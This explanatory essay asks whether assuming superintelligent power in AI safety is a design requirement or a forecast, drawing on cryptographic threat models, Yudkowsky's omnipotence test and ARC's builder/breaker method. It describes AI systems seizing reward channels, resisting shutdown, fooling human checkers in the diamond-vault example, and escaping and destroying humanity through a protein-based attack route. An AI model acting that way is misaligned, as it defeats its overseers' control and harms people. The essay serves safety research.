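# Worst-Case Assumptions About Superintelligence: Security Design or Forecast?

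## The omnipotence charge and the reply from cryptography

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The standard treatment of the idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which argued that such a system could escape human control and destroy humanity. This worry is one of the main reasons people work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

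Arguments about superintelligence tend to assume that the machine can talk its keepers into anything, break into any computer and invent in days what would take people decades. Critics object that nobody has shown that a machine could do these things. Their omnipotence charge is that people who make these arguments assume whatever power the argument requires, so no safeguard could ever count as enough.

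One reply comes from cryptography. Cryptographers design against an attacker who reads every message, knows the cipher in full and has more computers than exist, because a cipher that withstands such an attacker also withstands weaker ones. They aren't predicting that this attacker will appear. On this reply, the power of a superintelligence is likewise a design assumption, a condition that a system must withstand whether or not it is likely to occur, and not a forecast of what will happen or how probable it is.

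### The charge in its critics' words

The best-known form of the charge comes from *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a 2016 conference talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. He lays out six premises behind Bostrom's argument, several of which sound harmless (minds are ordinary physics, computers can still get much faster), and argues that they lead to a machine that persuades people to give it access to factories and can hack into any system. He compares this machine to the genie of folklore, calls it "omnipotent, omniscient", and says that believers who start out as atheists end up imagining an entity "functionally identical with God".

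Behind the mockery, Cegłowski argues that knowing a mind is very intelligent doesn't tell us what it can do. Stephen Hawking could not persuade a cat to get into a carrier, however well he modelled its behaviour. Australian troops with machine guns lost to emus in the 1930s. Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a chip on a desert island, because chipmaking depends on a whole civilisation rather than a few experts. Cegłowski also called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology", which was fairer in 2016 than it is now that researchers routinely test what language models can persuade people to do.

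Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make a related point in an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They hold the normal-technology view, on which AI is a powerful but ordinary technology that people can keep under control. They find intelligence a "slippery" notion and prefer to discuss capability and power, where power means the ability to modify one's environment. For a capable AI to cause a loss of control, its capability must first turn into power, and it must then act against human interests. They argue that people who presume superintelligence have more or less given up on preventing the first step, which leaves them "building a galaxy brain and then keeping it in a box". Containment looks hopeless to these people only because they have already assumed that the system will be so powerful.

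The charge is still being repeated. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (June 2026) passed on Cegłowski's version, including the example of the cat. The charge has also had direct answers. In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, Matthew Gray (2017) replied point by point for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, and discussed whether the core idea is right. The reply from cryptography does not address that question. It depends on whether assuming a superintelligence really resembles what cryptographers do.

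### How cryptographers choose an attacker

Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, described the habit of thought behind the practice. A children's ant farm used to come without ants, and the buyer sent in a card with an address for the company to mail them to. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that ants could travel by mail, but Schneier was interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone a customer named. He wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. Some readers protested that any good engineer thinks about failure. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, answered that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as what a flood does to the soil under a building. An intelligent attacker, such as a burglar, looks for the weakest point.

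The security mindset is the habit of asking how a system can be made to fail and distrusting safety that rests on unproven assumptions. The habit alone has no stopping point, because anyone can imagine another attack. Security engineers therefore judge a design against a threat model, a written statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can compute. The threat model for a bicycle lock might include a thief with bolt cutters and two minutes, but not one with a power saw. A buyer may think that model is too weak, but can at least see what it covers.

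Cryptographers have set the "knows" entry very high since the nineteenth century. Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), listed six requirements for a military cipher, the second of which was that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern form, in which a system's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon stated the assumption as "the enemy knows the system" in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), which gave the subject a theoretical basis.

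Kerckhoffs had a practical reason for this pessimism. He wrote that a secret apparatus in too many hands could be compromised in any engagement its holders fought, even if no clerk committed treason. He knew of precedents, including one from Napoleon's war in Spain, when a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Lerida and Mequinenza. Other authorities told Kerckhoffs that wartime orders lose their importance after three or four hours, so a cipher only needs to hold that long. He answered that a besieged commander's message to the relieving army matters for longer, and that an enemy who has broken one dispatch can instantly read the next one in the same key.

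Kerckhoffs drew on a modest forecast, that armies lose equipment, when he made this early strong-adversary assumption (the choice to design against an attacker at least as capable as any expected in practice). The assumption goes further than the forecast, because it also applies to ciphers that are never captured. Still, anyone who defends the AI analogy by saying that cryptographers pay no attention to likelihood is overstating the case.

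### Security as a game

A threat model also has to say what counts as a win for the attacker. "Reads the message" is too narrow. An attacker who learns only whether a message says yes or no may have learned everything worth knowing. Modern cryptographers get round this by defining security through a game between the attacker and a referee:

1. The referee picks a secret key at random.
2. The attacker writes any two messages of equal length and hands both over.
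3. The referee flips a coin to choose one of the two, encrypts it, and gives the attacker the result.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

An attacker who guesses without looking at the encrypted text is right half the time. Cryptographers define an attacker's advantage as the distance between the attacker's success rate and 1/2. A cipher is secure, in this sense, if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing gets more than a negligible advantage. "Feasible" means that the attacker's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the key, and "negligible" means that the advantage eventually shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer.

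The rules strongly favor the attacker, who has written both messages and needs to extract only a single bit. Real spies rarely have these advantages. In stricter versions of the game, the attacker may also ask for encryptions of other messages or decryptions of other ciphertexts, and real attacks have since shown that some of these powers are realistic. The rules are this generous so that the game also covers weaker attackers. A spy who knows only the language of a message, or half its contents, has a harder task than the attacker in the game, so a cipher that withstands that attacker also withstands the spy.

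The game quickly exposes a bad design, such as the amateur cipher that Eliezer Yudkowsky calls Fast XOR in *AI safety mindset*. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and has done much to bring cryptographers' habits into AI safety. In Fast XOR, the programmer combines a short secret string with the message by a simple operation on the bits, repeating the string until it covers the whole message. Suppose the string is eight letters long. The attacker submits two messages, one of sixteen As and one of eight As followed by eight Bs. The same eight secret letters cover both halves of whichever message the referee picks, so the two halves of the ciphertext match if the referee chose the first message and differ if the referee chose the second. The attacker wins every time with almost no computation. Yudkowsky attributes such designs to a failure to take the adversary's perspective, because the programmer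 pictures someone who looks at random-looking bits and gives up.

### Ten billion years as a margin

Cryptographers' figures for computing power can sound absurd to an outsider. Many ciphers in everyday use have a 128-bit key, a string of 128 zeros and ones, so an attacker who tries every key must test up to 2¹²⁸ of them, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. With a billion machines that each test a trillion keys a second, the attacker makes 10²¹ tries a second, and the search takes up to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, or a little over ten billion years. An attacker who stops after one year has roughly a one in eleven billion chance of having found the right key. In the game, that year of work raises the probability of winning from 1/2 to 1/2 plus about five parts in a hundred billion.

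Nobody predicts that this attacker will exist. Cryptographers quote the ten billion years to show the margin of safety. If the attacker's hardware turned out to be a million times faster, the search would still take about ten thousand years. A designer who finds that too thin can move to a 256-bit key, which squares the number of possibilities and adds almost no work for the user. That ease matters for the analogy with AI, because it lets cryptographers leave open how likely their attacker is. Knowing the likelihood would hardly change their choice of key length.

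However, this margin applies only to trying every key, which would take ten billion years. A clever attacker would look for a shortcut, and nobody has proved that the standard ciphers have none. Confidence in them rests on conjectures that certain problems are hard and on years of failed attempts by capable people. The number of keys therefore helps us judge what a superintelligence could do with its hardware, but not what it could do with its ingenuity, which is what most people worry about.

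### Unlimited computing without the key

The one-time pad is a cipher that needs no such conjecture. Two people share a random key as long as the message, add it to the message letter by letter, and never use it again. Shannon proved that this is secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

A five-letter ciphertext has 26⁵, or 11,881,376, possible keys, all equally likely. An attacker with unlimited computing can try them all in an instant, but gets back every five-letter string exactly once, including FIGHT and YIELD. Because each of these words comes from exactly one key, the ciphertext does not change the odds between them. The attacker therefore wins the game with probability exactly 1/2. More computing power or intelligence does not help, because the ciphertext contains no information about which of the two was encrypted.

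That attacker has unlimited computing power but no access to the key. Anyone who bribes the clerk for the key can read the message. If the clerk uses the same key twice, the attacker can subtract one ciphertext from the other, which cancels the key and leaves a result that depends only on the two messages. Shannon showed that any cipher with perfect secrecy must meet the same demands on its keys.

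Even in the most extreme case, cryptographers do not assume an omnipotent attacker. An omnipotent attacker would have the key, so it would win the game against the one-time pad as easily as against Fast XOR, and a test that every cipher fails can't help anyone choose between ciphers. A threat model needs a strong attacker, but it also has to specify what that attacker can do and set some limit the defender can rely on.

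### What a superintelligence assumption would have to specify

A fair version of the omnipotence charge, then, is a demand to state the threat model. Some parts of that model are easier to specify than others.

Computing power is probably the easiest to bound. A designer can assume a maximum number of operations, with as large a margin as seems prudent, and no amount of intelligence speeds up a blind search through 2¹²⁸ keys. Knowledge is manageable too, since Kerckhoffs's rule from 1883 carries over quite well. The designer should assume that the AI knows how its monitors work, then ask what serves as the key. It might be a random choice, made after the AI has acted, of which actions a person will inspect.

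The attacker's goal is harder to specify. In the game, the attacker tries to guess a coin flip, and the referee can check the answer. A designer of AI safeguards has to define what counts as losing, such as the AI copying itself to an outside server or switching off a monitor. An AI is also not necessarily an adversary. Yudkowsky grants that it will not be one if everything goes right. In the dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, he emphasizes optimization rather than hostility, because a process that keeps selecting for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined, even if nothing wishes them harm.

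Real systems tend to fail on the reach entry of their threat model, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a story. A builder puts a password-checking machine in a fortress and proves mathematically that it can answer only "Yep" or "Nope". The machine compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first wrong one, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is correct. An attacker who times the responses can work out the password with enough guesses. The builder's proof is correct, but the threat model left out response times.

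With an AI, the omitted channel may well be a person. Yudkowsky regards human brains as complicated, poorly understood systems with "no security guarantees", and expects any superhuman adversary that can show people information to be able to manipulate them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. A threat model can't settle this disagreement, but it shows how much a given design depends on the answer. If a safeguard works only when its operators can't be persuaded, its designer should say so. The normal-technology camp can't consistently object to stating such assumptions, because it also borrows from computer security. Among the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend is the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs.

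Yudkowsky himself doubts that anyone could fill in the list and still win. He adapts Schneier's distinction between ciphers that stop a kid sister and ciphers that stop major governments, adding a third kind of security that would stop a superintelligence from getting what it wants, which he calls unobtainable. He advises avoiding such an adversary altogether by building an AI that does not want to defeat its safeguards. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, he proposes testing whether an AI would stay safe, or fail safely, even if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. The test deliberately removes every limit, so it would be useless as a threat model for a box, since every box would fail. It can still distinguish between AIs, because the result depends on what each AI would choose to do.

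The charge therefore applies to anyone who grants an AI unlimited power and then declares each proposed barrier inadequate. It doesn't apply to a designer who states the limits of the assumed attacker, or to questions about the AI's aims.

### Three questions in one dispute

An example from Schneier's essay helps separate the questions the two sides are arguing about. A student in a computer security course collected her car from a dealership's service department by giving only her last name, and realised that a thief could do the same. Her observation shows that the procedure fails against a thief who knows a customer's name, but crime figures would show whether thieves actually steal cars this way. Whether the dealership should pay for identity checks depends on those figures and on other considerations, such as its liability and insurance. Schneier wondered about both, but treated them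 as separate from the skill of noticing the flaw.

The dispute over superintelligence mixes the same three questions of what to build, what will happen, and what to spend or forbid. A designer can require a safeguard to hold against an AI far more capable than any in existence without predicting when such an AI will arrive. The examples of the cat and the emus are objections to the forecast that a very intelligent machine would get its way. They are not objections to the design requirement, just as it is no objection to a 128-bit key that nobody owns a billion code-breaking machines. Anyone who makes the forecast needs evidence for it, and the fact that cryptographers assume worse is not evidence. Cegłowski's complaint about "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities" concerns the last question, whether the danger justifies putting AI research ahead of malaria or poverty. The cryptographer's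 safety margin does not answer that complaint, because a longer key costs almost nothing and a ban on training more capable AI would cost a great deal.

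## The case for assuming great power when designing AI

The omnipotence test is the strictest form of the design position. If an AI would do something terrible once it knew everything and could do anything, then only a lack of knowledge and power prevents it from doing so now, and Yudkowsky thinks the programmer should write different code.

An AI with few options may behave well because its designers gave it good aims or because it has no way to behave badly, and an observer would see the same behaviour in both cases. Designers can distinguish these explanations by asking what the AI would do if it had every option. The argument holds even if an omnipotent AI is impossible.

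MIRI turned this into an exercise for new researchers, which Yudkowsky describes in *AI safety mindset*. The newcomer imagines a hypercomputer, a machine with unlimited computing power, and writes a simple program that would do something useful on it or, failing that, one that would destroy the world. Senior researchers then argue about what the program would do, which is often not what the newcomer expected.

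Assuming great power can reveal flaws in a design. One example is AIXI, a mathematical design for a general intelligence by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which no real computer could run. AIXI takes whatever actions lead to the most reward, where reward is a number arriving on a particular input channel. Hutter pictured its creators controlling that channel and using it to train AIXI. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's who had spent a summer working with Yudkowsky, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking the channel away from its creators. This showed that a harmless-sounding objective, pursued without limits, would put the machine in conflict with the people in charge of it. It was not a forecast about AIXI, since nobody could build it. Because Hutter had specified the design completely, nobody could reply that he had meant something else.

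### A bug that needs four planets in a row

Yudkowsky compares a failed omnipotence test to a bug in a rocket. If NASA's engineers found that an alignment of four planets would crash their code and make the engines explode, they would call it a major bug even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years. They would do so because a program that fails in one strange case is handling some more general case wrongly, and nobody yet knows how far the general case extends. Similarly, the developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, treat any bug that crashes a program as a security flaw, however unusual its trigger.

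Yudkowsky also quotes a story about companies that sent automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, and assumed that any replies would vanish. Someone registered the domain and started receiving the replies, along with bounced messages that contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. An engineer who simply refused to direct mail to somebody else's domain would have avoided this without having to be clever enough to foresee that some of the mail would be sensitive.

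The rocket comparison is imperfect, though. Planets do line up eventually, and NASA can presumably fix the crash with a modest amount of work. No AI will ever be omnipotent, and nobody knows how much work it would take to build one that passes the test. Yudkowsky accepts that chasing exotic bugs may be a poor use of money for a word processor. The rule makes sense when a failure would be catastrophic and there is no second attempt, so it depends on a judgment about the stakes, even if not about the odds.

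### Guesses that safety should not rest on

Suppose programmers plan to watch an AI for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button if they see one. This plan works only if no gain happens faster than a person can react. The programmers may have good reason to expect that, for example if every gain so far has taken at least a day. Yudkowsky objects that they have made this guess "load-bearing" when they could instead design the AI to notice when it has gained an ability that nobody has approved, and to pause itself until somebody does. He makes this objection without arguing that a sudden jump is likely.

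He makes the same point about how an AI chooses its plans. If its designers blacklist the features that make a plan bad, every new kind of plan is allowed until someone thinks to forbid it, whereas a whitelist rules out new kinds of plan until someone approves them. A sudden increase in the AI's options is therefore dangerous under a blacklist but makes little difference under a whitelist.

These alternatives still contain guesses. The AI that pauses itself has to recognise when it has gained a new ability, and Yudkowsky says only that detecting such a case "ought to be possible". But this guess is better than the old one about how fast an unfamiliar machine might improve, because it concerns the designers' own code, which they can study and test.

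Yudkowsky describes two lines of defence, each planned on the assumption that the other has failed. Designers first assume that every barrier will fail, and try to build an AI that stays harmless or fails safely whatever it learns or gains. Then they assume that this has failed, and add barriers that could prevent a total catastrophe. For example, they might build an AI that doesn't want to open unapproved channels to the outside world, and also put its hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, well away from any cellphone tower.

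Yudkowsky applies the most extreme version of the assumption to the AI's aims, but the barriers need to hold only against an AI that has realistic power and cannot break the laws of physics. To build them, designers need some idea of what the AI can really do. Yudkowsky calls estimating this "a reasonable project", which is an important concession to the critics in the previous section.

### Avoiding the contest

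The omnipotence test is based on a broader rule that Yudkowsky calls the non-adversarial principle. Under this principle, developers should never build a computation that tries to hurt them and then try to stop it. If an AI is searching for a way past a security measure, the design has already failed, even if everyone expects the AI not to find one. With an off switch, developers should first ask how to build an AI that doesn't object to being switched off, and only then how to protect the switch. The protection is a backup, like the containment shell of a nuclear plant, which operators don't plan on needing.

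AI design differs from cryptography in that developers have some control over their system's goals. Cryptographers can't choose what an attacker wants, so they assume a strong attacker and build strong defenses. For AI developers, assuming great power is a reason to rely less on defenses and work more on the system's goals.

It is unclear whether anyone can give an AI suitable aims. An AI looking for ways to fetch coffee will, if it is capable enough, recognize that it can't do so once someone has switched it off, so its search tends to include ways to stay switched on. Developers still have no general method for making an AI pursue a task without also looking for ways to avoid being switched off.

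*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by LawZero, a research organisation, to build an AI with no preferences about how the world turns out. It treats agency as a combination of affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and aims to limit the first two while pursuing the third. The proposal depends on whether even very deep understanding can be kept separate from such preferences. If it can, the system could learn every fact, as in the omnipotence test, without becoming dangerous. This does not cover unlimited power to act, which the proposal guards against with an ordinary barrier, limiting the system's affordances.

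### Why safety carries over to weaker attackers

Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate privately even if an eavesdropper reads everything they send. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) imagines somebody objecting to its invention on the grounds that it is unrealistically pessimistic to assume someone is always listening. The cryptographer agrees that usually nobody is, but replies that a simple, pessimistic threat model is convenient for solving the technical problem. Either the cryptographer finds a method that also works in every less pessimistic situation, or learns that people will have to stop the eavesdropping in some other way.

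If no strategy open to a strong attacker can defeat a design, the design is also secure against an attacker with only some of that attacker's powers, because removing powers removes strategies and adds none. This reasoning doesn't depend on probabilities, so a designer can assume a strong attacker without forecasting one. But a design that is secure against a weak attacker may fail against a stronger one, just as a lock that stops everyone with hand tools may not stop someone with a power saw.

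The rule holds only if the weaker attacker's powers are a subset of the stronger one's, which the ordinary meaning of "weaker" doesn't guarantee. For example, a designer might plan for an attacker with enormous computing power but overlook that an amateur could time a password checker's responses. Assuming even more computing power doesn't protect against an ability the designer left out.

The other condition matters more for AI. The rule applies when *no* available strategy would succeed, but the omnipotence test is about which strategy the AI would *choose*, and an AI that chooses safely among many options may not choose safely among fewer. Suppose a medical AI ranks its plans only by how many patients they cure. A trial with volunteers would cure 60, a trial on unwilling patients would cure 80, and a perfect drug, which only an omnipotent AI could make, would cure 100 and harm nobody.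 With every option open, the AI picks the perfect drug. Without that option, it picks the trial on unwilling patients. An AI could therefore behave well when omnipotent and badly when it is merely very capable, so the omnipotence test doesn't provide the cryptographer's guarantee. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this, because he wants the AI to stay safe *even if* it became omnipotent, which is a requirement on top of ordinary safety.

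### Scaling up, scaling down and falling out of step

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, filled part of this gap in a short essay, *Robustness to Scale*. Conjecture, an AI company that worked on alignment, restates the three properties he defined in *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022). A proposal is robust to scaling up if it keeps working as the AI gets better, and robust to scaling down if it keeps working when the AI is less than perfect. It is robust to relative scale if it doesn't depend on different parts of the system being equally capable.

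The omnipotence test is mostly about scaling up, but a design can also fail when scaled down. An AI that acts only on its predictions of what people would approve of will do only what people would accept if those predictions are perfect. With mediocre predictions it makes mistakes, and if each prediction builds on earlier ones, the mistakes can pile up until the system is pursuing something nobody asked for. A designer who thought only about the all-knowing version would miss this. In Conjecture's essay, the author partly admits to this oversight, having found scaling up obviously important and only recently seen the point of scaling down.

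In any system where one part proposes plans and another checks them for problems, the relative power of the two parts matters, because a stronger proposer may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's description of the omnipotence test, a commenter the others call Paul asks whether a system really has to stay safe when one of its parts becomes omniscient and the rest do not. He finds that ambitious, and he doesn't expect large gaps in power to open up unnoticed. Another participant replies that of course it has to, and that the designers should have made the system detect such a gap and then limit the stronger part or shut down. He or she also asks what would keep Paul's system safe then. A third participant points out that Paul had called the situation unlikely, not safe. Paul was making a forecast, while the person who replied to him was stating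 a design requirement.

Garrabrant wrote that proposals that don't seem strongly robust to scale make him very worried. His worry rested partly on a forecast that large gains in capability could come very quickly. But he also thought robustness to scale was very difficult to achieve, and accepted that people might have to build an AI without it. If they do, he thought they should at least realise they are doing so.

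### The builder and the breaker

Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned worst-case thinking into a working method. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes it as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train an AI, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the training would produce a bad result. The builder can dispute the situation or make a new proposal, and one researcher can play both parts.

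Their running example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. But some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. The prediction model must have represented the tampering in some form to predict the video, so the researchers want to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

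The builder first proposes to train the reporter on easy cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones. The breaker answers that this training could produce either of two reporters. One translates what the prediction model has computed, and the other calculates what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers in the easy cases, so the training doesn't favour the honest one. When the AI tampers with the camera in a way people can't detect, the second reporter will answer that the diamond is safe.

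In the next round, the builder has a person operate the vault and try to fool other people, so that the operator knows the right answer even when viewers don't. But a dishonest reporter could still pass by checking for every trick a human operator might think of, say a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. It would fail only when the AI used a physical principle that people don't know. The builder then suggests that AI assistants teach people those principles. The breaker replies that a neural network might acquire such knowledge through training with far fewer resources than science needs, in which case people could never catch up using similar resources.

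None of these replies has to be probable. For instance, the breaker assumes that the AI reasons with a single tidy probabilistic model, though Christiano and colleagues agree that a real AI would be much messier. They accept the assumption because it is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, and a training method meant to work in every case has to work in that one. ARC describes a similar general policy, under which its researchers are unsatisfied with an algorithm if they can see any plausible story of how it eventually breaks down.

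The requirement that the story be "plausible" keeps the breaker from granting the AI whatever power the story needs. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, describes a story of his that failed this requirement. He had imagined an AI that predicts the world by simulating it in fine physical detail, and that can read off what the camera will show without linking its simulation to anything people care about. This turned out to be impossible, because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of the simulated world. He discarded the story, then found a more modest version, with a less detailed simulation, that caused the same trouble. His example is evidence against the omnipotence charge, which holds that nobody ever checks the powers these arguments give the AI.

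Outsiders easily mistake a breaker's objections for predictions. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on ARC's game, gives the example of wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal, as AIXI would. Alignment researchers claim only that rewards alone can't rule out wireheading, but according to the essay, someone could read a lot of their work and reasonably conclude that the field is confident AIs will wirehead. The essay also considers a safety plan that relies on the AI wireheading. A good breaker would attack that plan just as hard, by asking what happens if the AI doesn't wirehead.

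### Six reasons to assume the worst

The cryptographer's answer is one of six reasons Shlegeris lists for worst-case thinking. He wrote the list because he thought people in AI safety were conflating these reasons, and he had just noticed himself doing it. For each reason, he suggests a different reply to someone who calls the scenario far-fetched.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Reply to "that's far-fetched" |
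|---|---|
| Something is optimizing against you | It's a strange action, but a powerful search is looking for actions like it |
| Most of the possible results are bad | It isn't far-fetched, so let's argue about the actual odds |
| You want a solution that works in general | Perhaps, but a solution here will probably work everywhere |
| Your effort makes the most difference in bad worlds | Perhaps, but this is where help counts most |
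| Many unlikely things could each go wrong | This one probably won't happen, but it's still worth preventing |
| People tend to plan too optimistically | (Shlegeris gives none) |

Shlegeris noticed that he had been confusing the first two. Suppose an AI that wants to cause harm is proposing actions, and ten smart people check each one. Blocking most of its harmful options achieves very little, because the AI will look for one that the checkers missed. This is adversarial selection, in which a search for the cases where a safeguard fails makes rare failures likely. Training is different, in his view, because it isn't aimed at producing a harmful AI. If half of the AIs that it might produce are safe, the developers have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. The risk therefore depends on how common the dangerous ones are, not just on whether one could exist.

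The fourth reason is that work on alignment does the most good when the outcome is a toss-up. Shlegeris supposes that humanity's chance of success, *p*, follows a logistic curve as progress on alignment catches up with the difficulty of the problem. This curve is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steepest in the middle, so a little extra progress raises *p* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). That product is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%, so the same work does about 25 times as much good in a toss-up world as in one where the outcome is nearly settled. People who think success is likely should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than they expect. The argument doesn't support pessimistic planning for people who think failure is likely, because they should work on scenarios that are *better* than they expect. It also depends on a forecast, since the advantage of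 working on a toss-up world disappears if that world is 25 times less probable than the others.

The fifth reason, which Shlegeris calls "Murphyjitsu", is that at least one of many unlikely problems may well happen. He thinks it unlikely that a terrorist will infiltrate the team that labels an AI's training data, but he guesses that there are a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had a 1% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

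Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested sorting these reasons by whether they support believing that things will in fact go badly or focusing effort on the worlds where they do. Adversarial selection and a high proportion of bad results belong in the first group, and the human tendency to plan too optimistically seems to belong there too. These are claims about what will happen, so anyone who relies on them needs evidence. The wish for a general solution and the search for the place where effort counts most belong in the second group. Of the six reasons, only the wish for a general solution fully matches what cryptographers do, and a designer can act on it without settling how likely the bad case is.

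### When the requirement is too strict

A worst-case requirement is useful only if some design can meet it. In the reply Shlegeris suggests to designers, they should carry on only until someone convinces them that their pessimism makes the problem impossible. Christiano admits that worst-case alignment "may just be an impossible task". In 2021 he gave a 25–50% chance of finding a method that at least appears to work, and said his optimism was based on a soup of intuitions.

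One of those intuitions is about which kinds of failure people can rule out completely. Christiano says his gut reaction would be to question why engineers should be able to design a bridge that stands up even in the worst case. He feels differently about software. Opening a malicious compressed file shouldn't make a computer record its owner's keystrokes and send them to a stranger, and programmers who write their code properly can prevent this whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. He hopes developers can likewise rule out completely an AI that deceives them and resists correction. Yudkowsky objected that such behaviour is the default result of optimizing for almost anything, and that nobody can yet write down how to avoid it. Christiano largely accepted this, since careless code is insecure by default too, but he didn't think it made the failure unavoidable.

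He also argues that the worst case may be easier to study than the realistic one. A researcher can think up a story of failure in an afternoon, using a toy example, but needs experiments to find out how a real AI behaves. He expects to learn something even if the project fails, because the researchers would probably find a simple "hard case" that explains why alignment is difficult.

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress on the diamond problem by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why it is hard. ARC later said that it had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in their report. It turned to a plan for detecting when a model's answer looks right but comes from an abnormal process inside the model. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by an ARC researcher, that plan is now mostly on hold, and nobody has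 managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture. Five years without a solution count against the more hopeful end of Christiano's range, though they don't prove that no solution exists.

One of the obstacles comes from cryptography itself. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does when run. If a neural network's internal numbers were scrambled like that, studying them would be hopeless. ARC's way around this is to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. This in effect changes the threat model by giving the defender something that the worst-case attacker can't take away, much as cryptographers give the defender a secret key.

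A requirement that can be met can still do harm if it leads researchers to discard designs that would have been good enough. ARC acknowledges that its method "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". A commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* gives the example of developers who reward an AI for approaching diamonds. The AI might come to value diamonds or whatever the training process rewards, depending on details of the training that researchers could investigate now. A breaker who shows only that the bad result is possible pushes researchers towards "extremely complicated" schemes for preventing it, and they stop studying the simple method that might have worked.

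The essay's author replies that the builder is free to make this argument, and that researchers should treat a breaker's objection as a reason to look elsewhere for a while, then return to the simple method if everything else gets stuck. The game also works with probabilities, so that the builder claims only that a plan will probably succeed and the breaker has to find objections likely enough to matter. This is a reasonable defence of the game, but a weaker defence of the strict version that ARC adopted, in which a single plausible failure rules out a proposal. The commenter's example seems to me a fair objection to that version.

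But ARC doesn't apply the strict standard to everything. It considers a full mathematical proof of safety too much to ask. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* also distinguishes between a neural network and the world it deals with. Training has heavily optimized the network to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, so ARC won't assume that behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has. But ARC is content to use a sample to estimate the mix of homework and relationship questions that people ask a chatbot, because nothing has optimized that mix.

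## The case that great power is a forecast

A breaker in ARC's game doesn't have to believe the failure stories the game produces, but Yudkowsky believes one of them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, predict that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth. Because of this prediction, they want governments to halt AI development. The AI start-up Mechanize has attacked the prediction as unfalsifiable. Showing that a bad case is unlikely would refute the book but not a design requirement, so Yudkowsky and Soares need evidence that their bad case is likely, which a designer doesn't need.

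### What Yudkowsky and Soares predict

The book compares us to Aztecs who watched Spanish ships arrive and could not have guessed that the people aboard had sticks that killed at a distance. Its middle part follows Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from its developer and destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this story as one possible route and are confident only about the ending.

Yudkowsky calls being confident of the result without knowing the route to it "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Set Sail For Fail?*, on the blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón illustrates it with the Go program AlphaGo, which will beat you even though you can't predict its moves. Ricón takes the danger from AI seriously, but he objects to treating the AI's victory as an axiom, because if an AI always finds a way, there is no point in studying how it might win or which defences might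 stop it. He also doubts that the comparison with Go extends to the whole world. People roughly know the laws of physics, and he thinks it very unlikely that social life contains big regularities that only a machine could find and exploit.

Yudkowsky has sometimes described a route, as in a 2022 passage that Ricón quotes. An AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture builds microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and strike on a timer. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model" because he expects a real superintelligence to do at least this well. Ricón thinks scenarios like this make many readers stop listening.

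Yudkowsky rejects the charge that he assumes a superintelligence could do anything. For example, he holds that it could not cross the space between galaxies much faster than light. Physics seems to forbid this, and if anyone could do it, we would probably see other civilisations' work all over the sky. He complains that sceptics call things impossible when people have already done them. Security researchers have recovered a secret key from a phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers plugged into the same USB hub. Others have made a computer broadcast data at cellphone frequencies just by controlling how it uses its memory.

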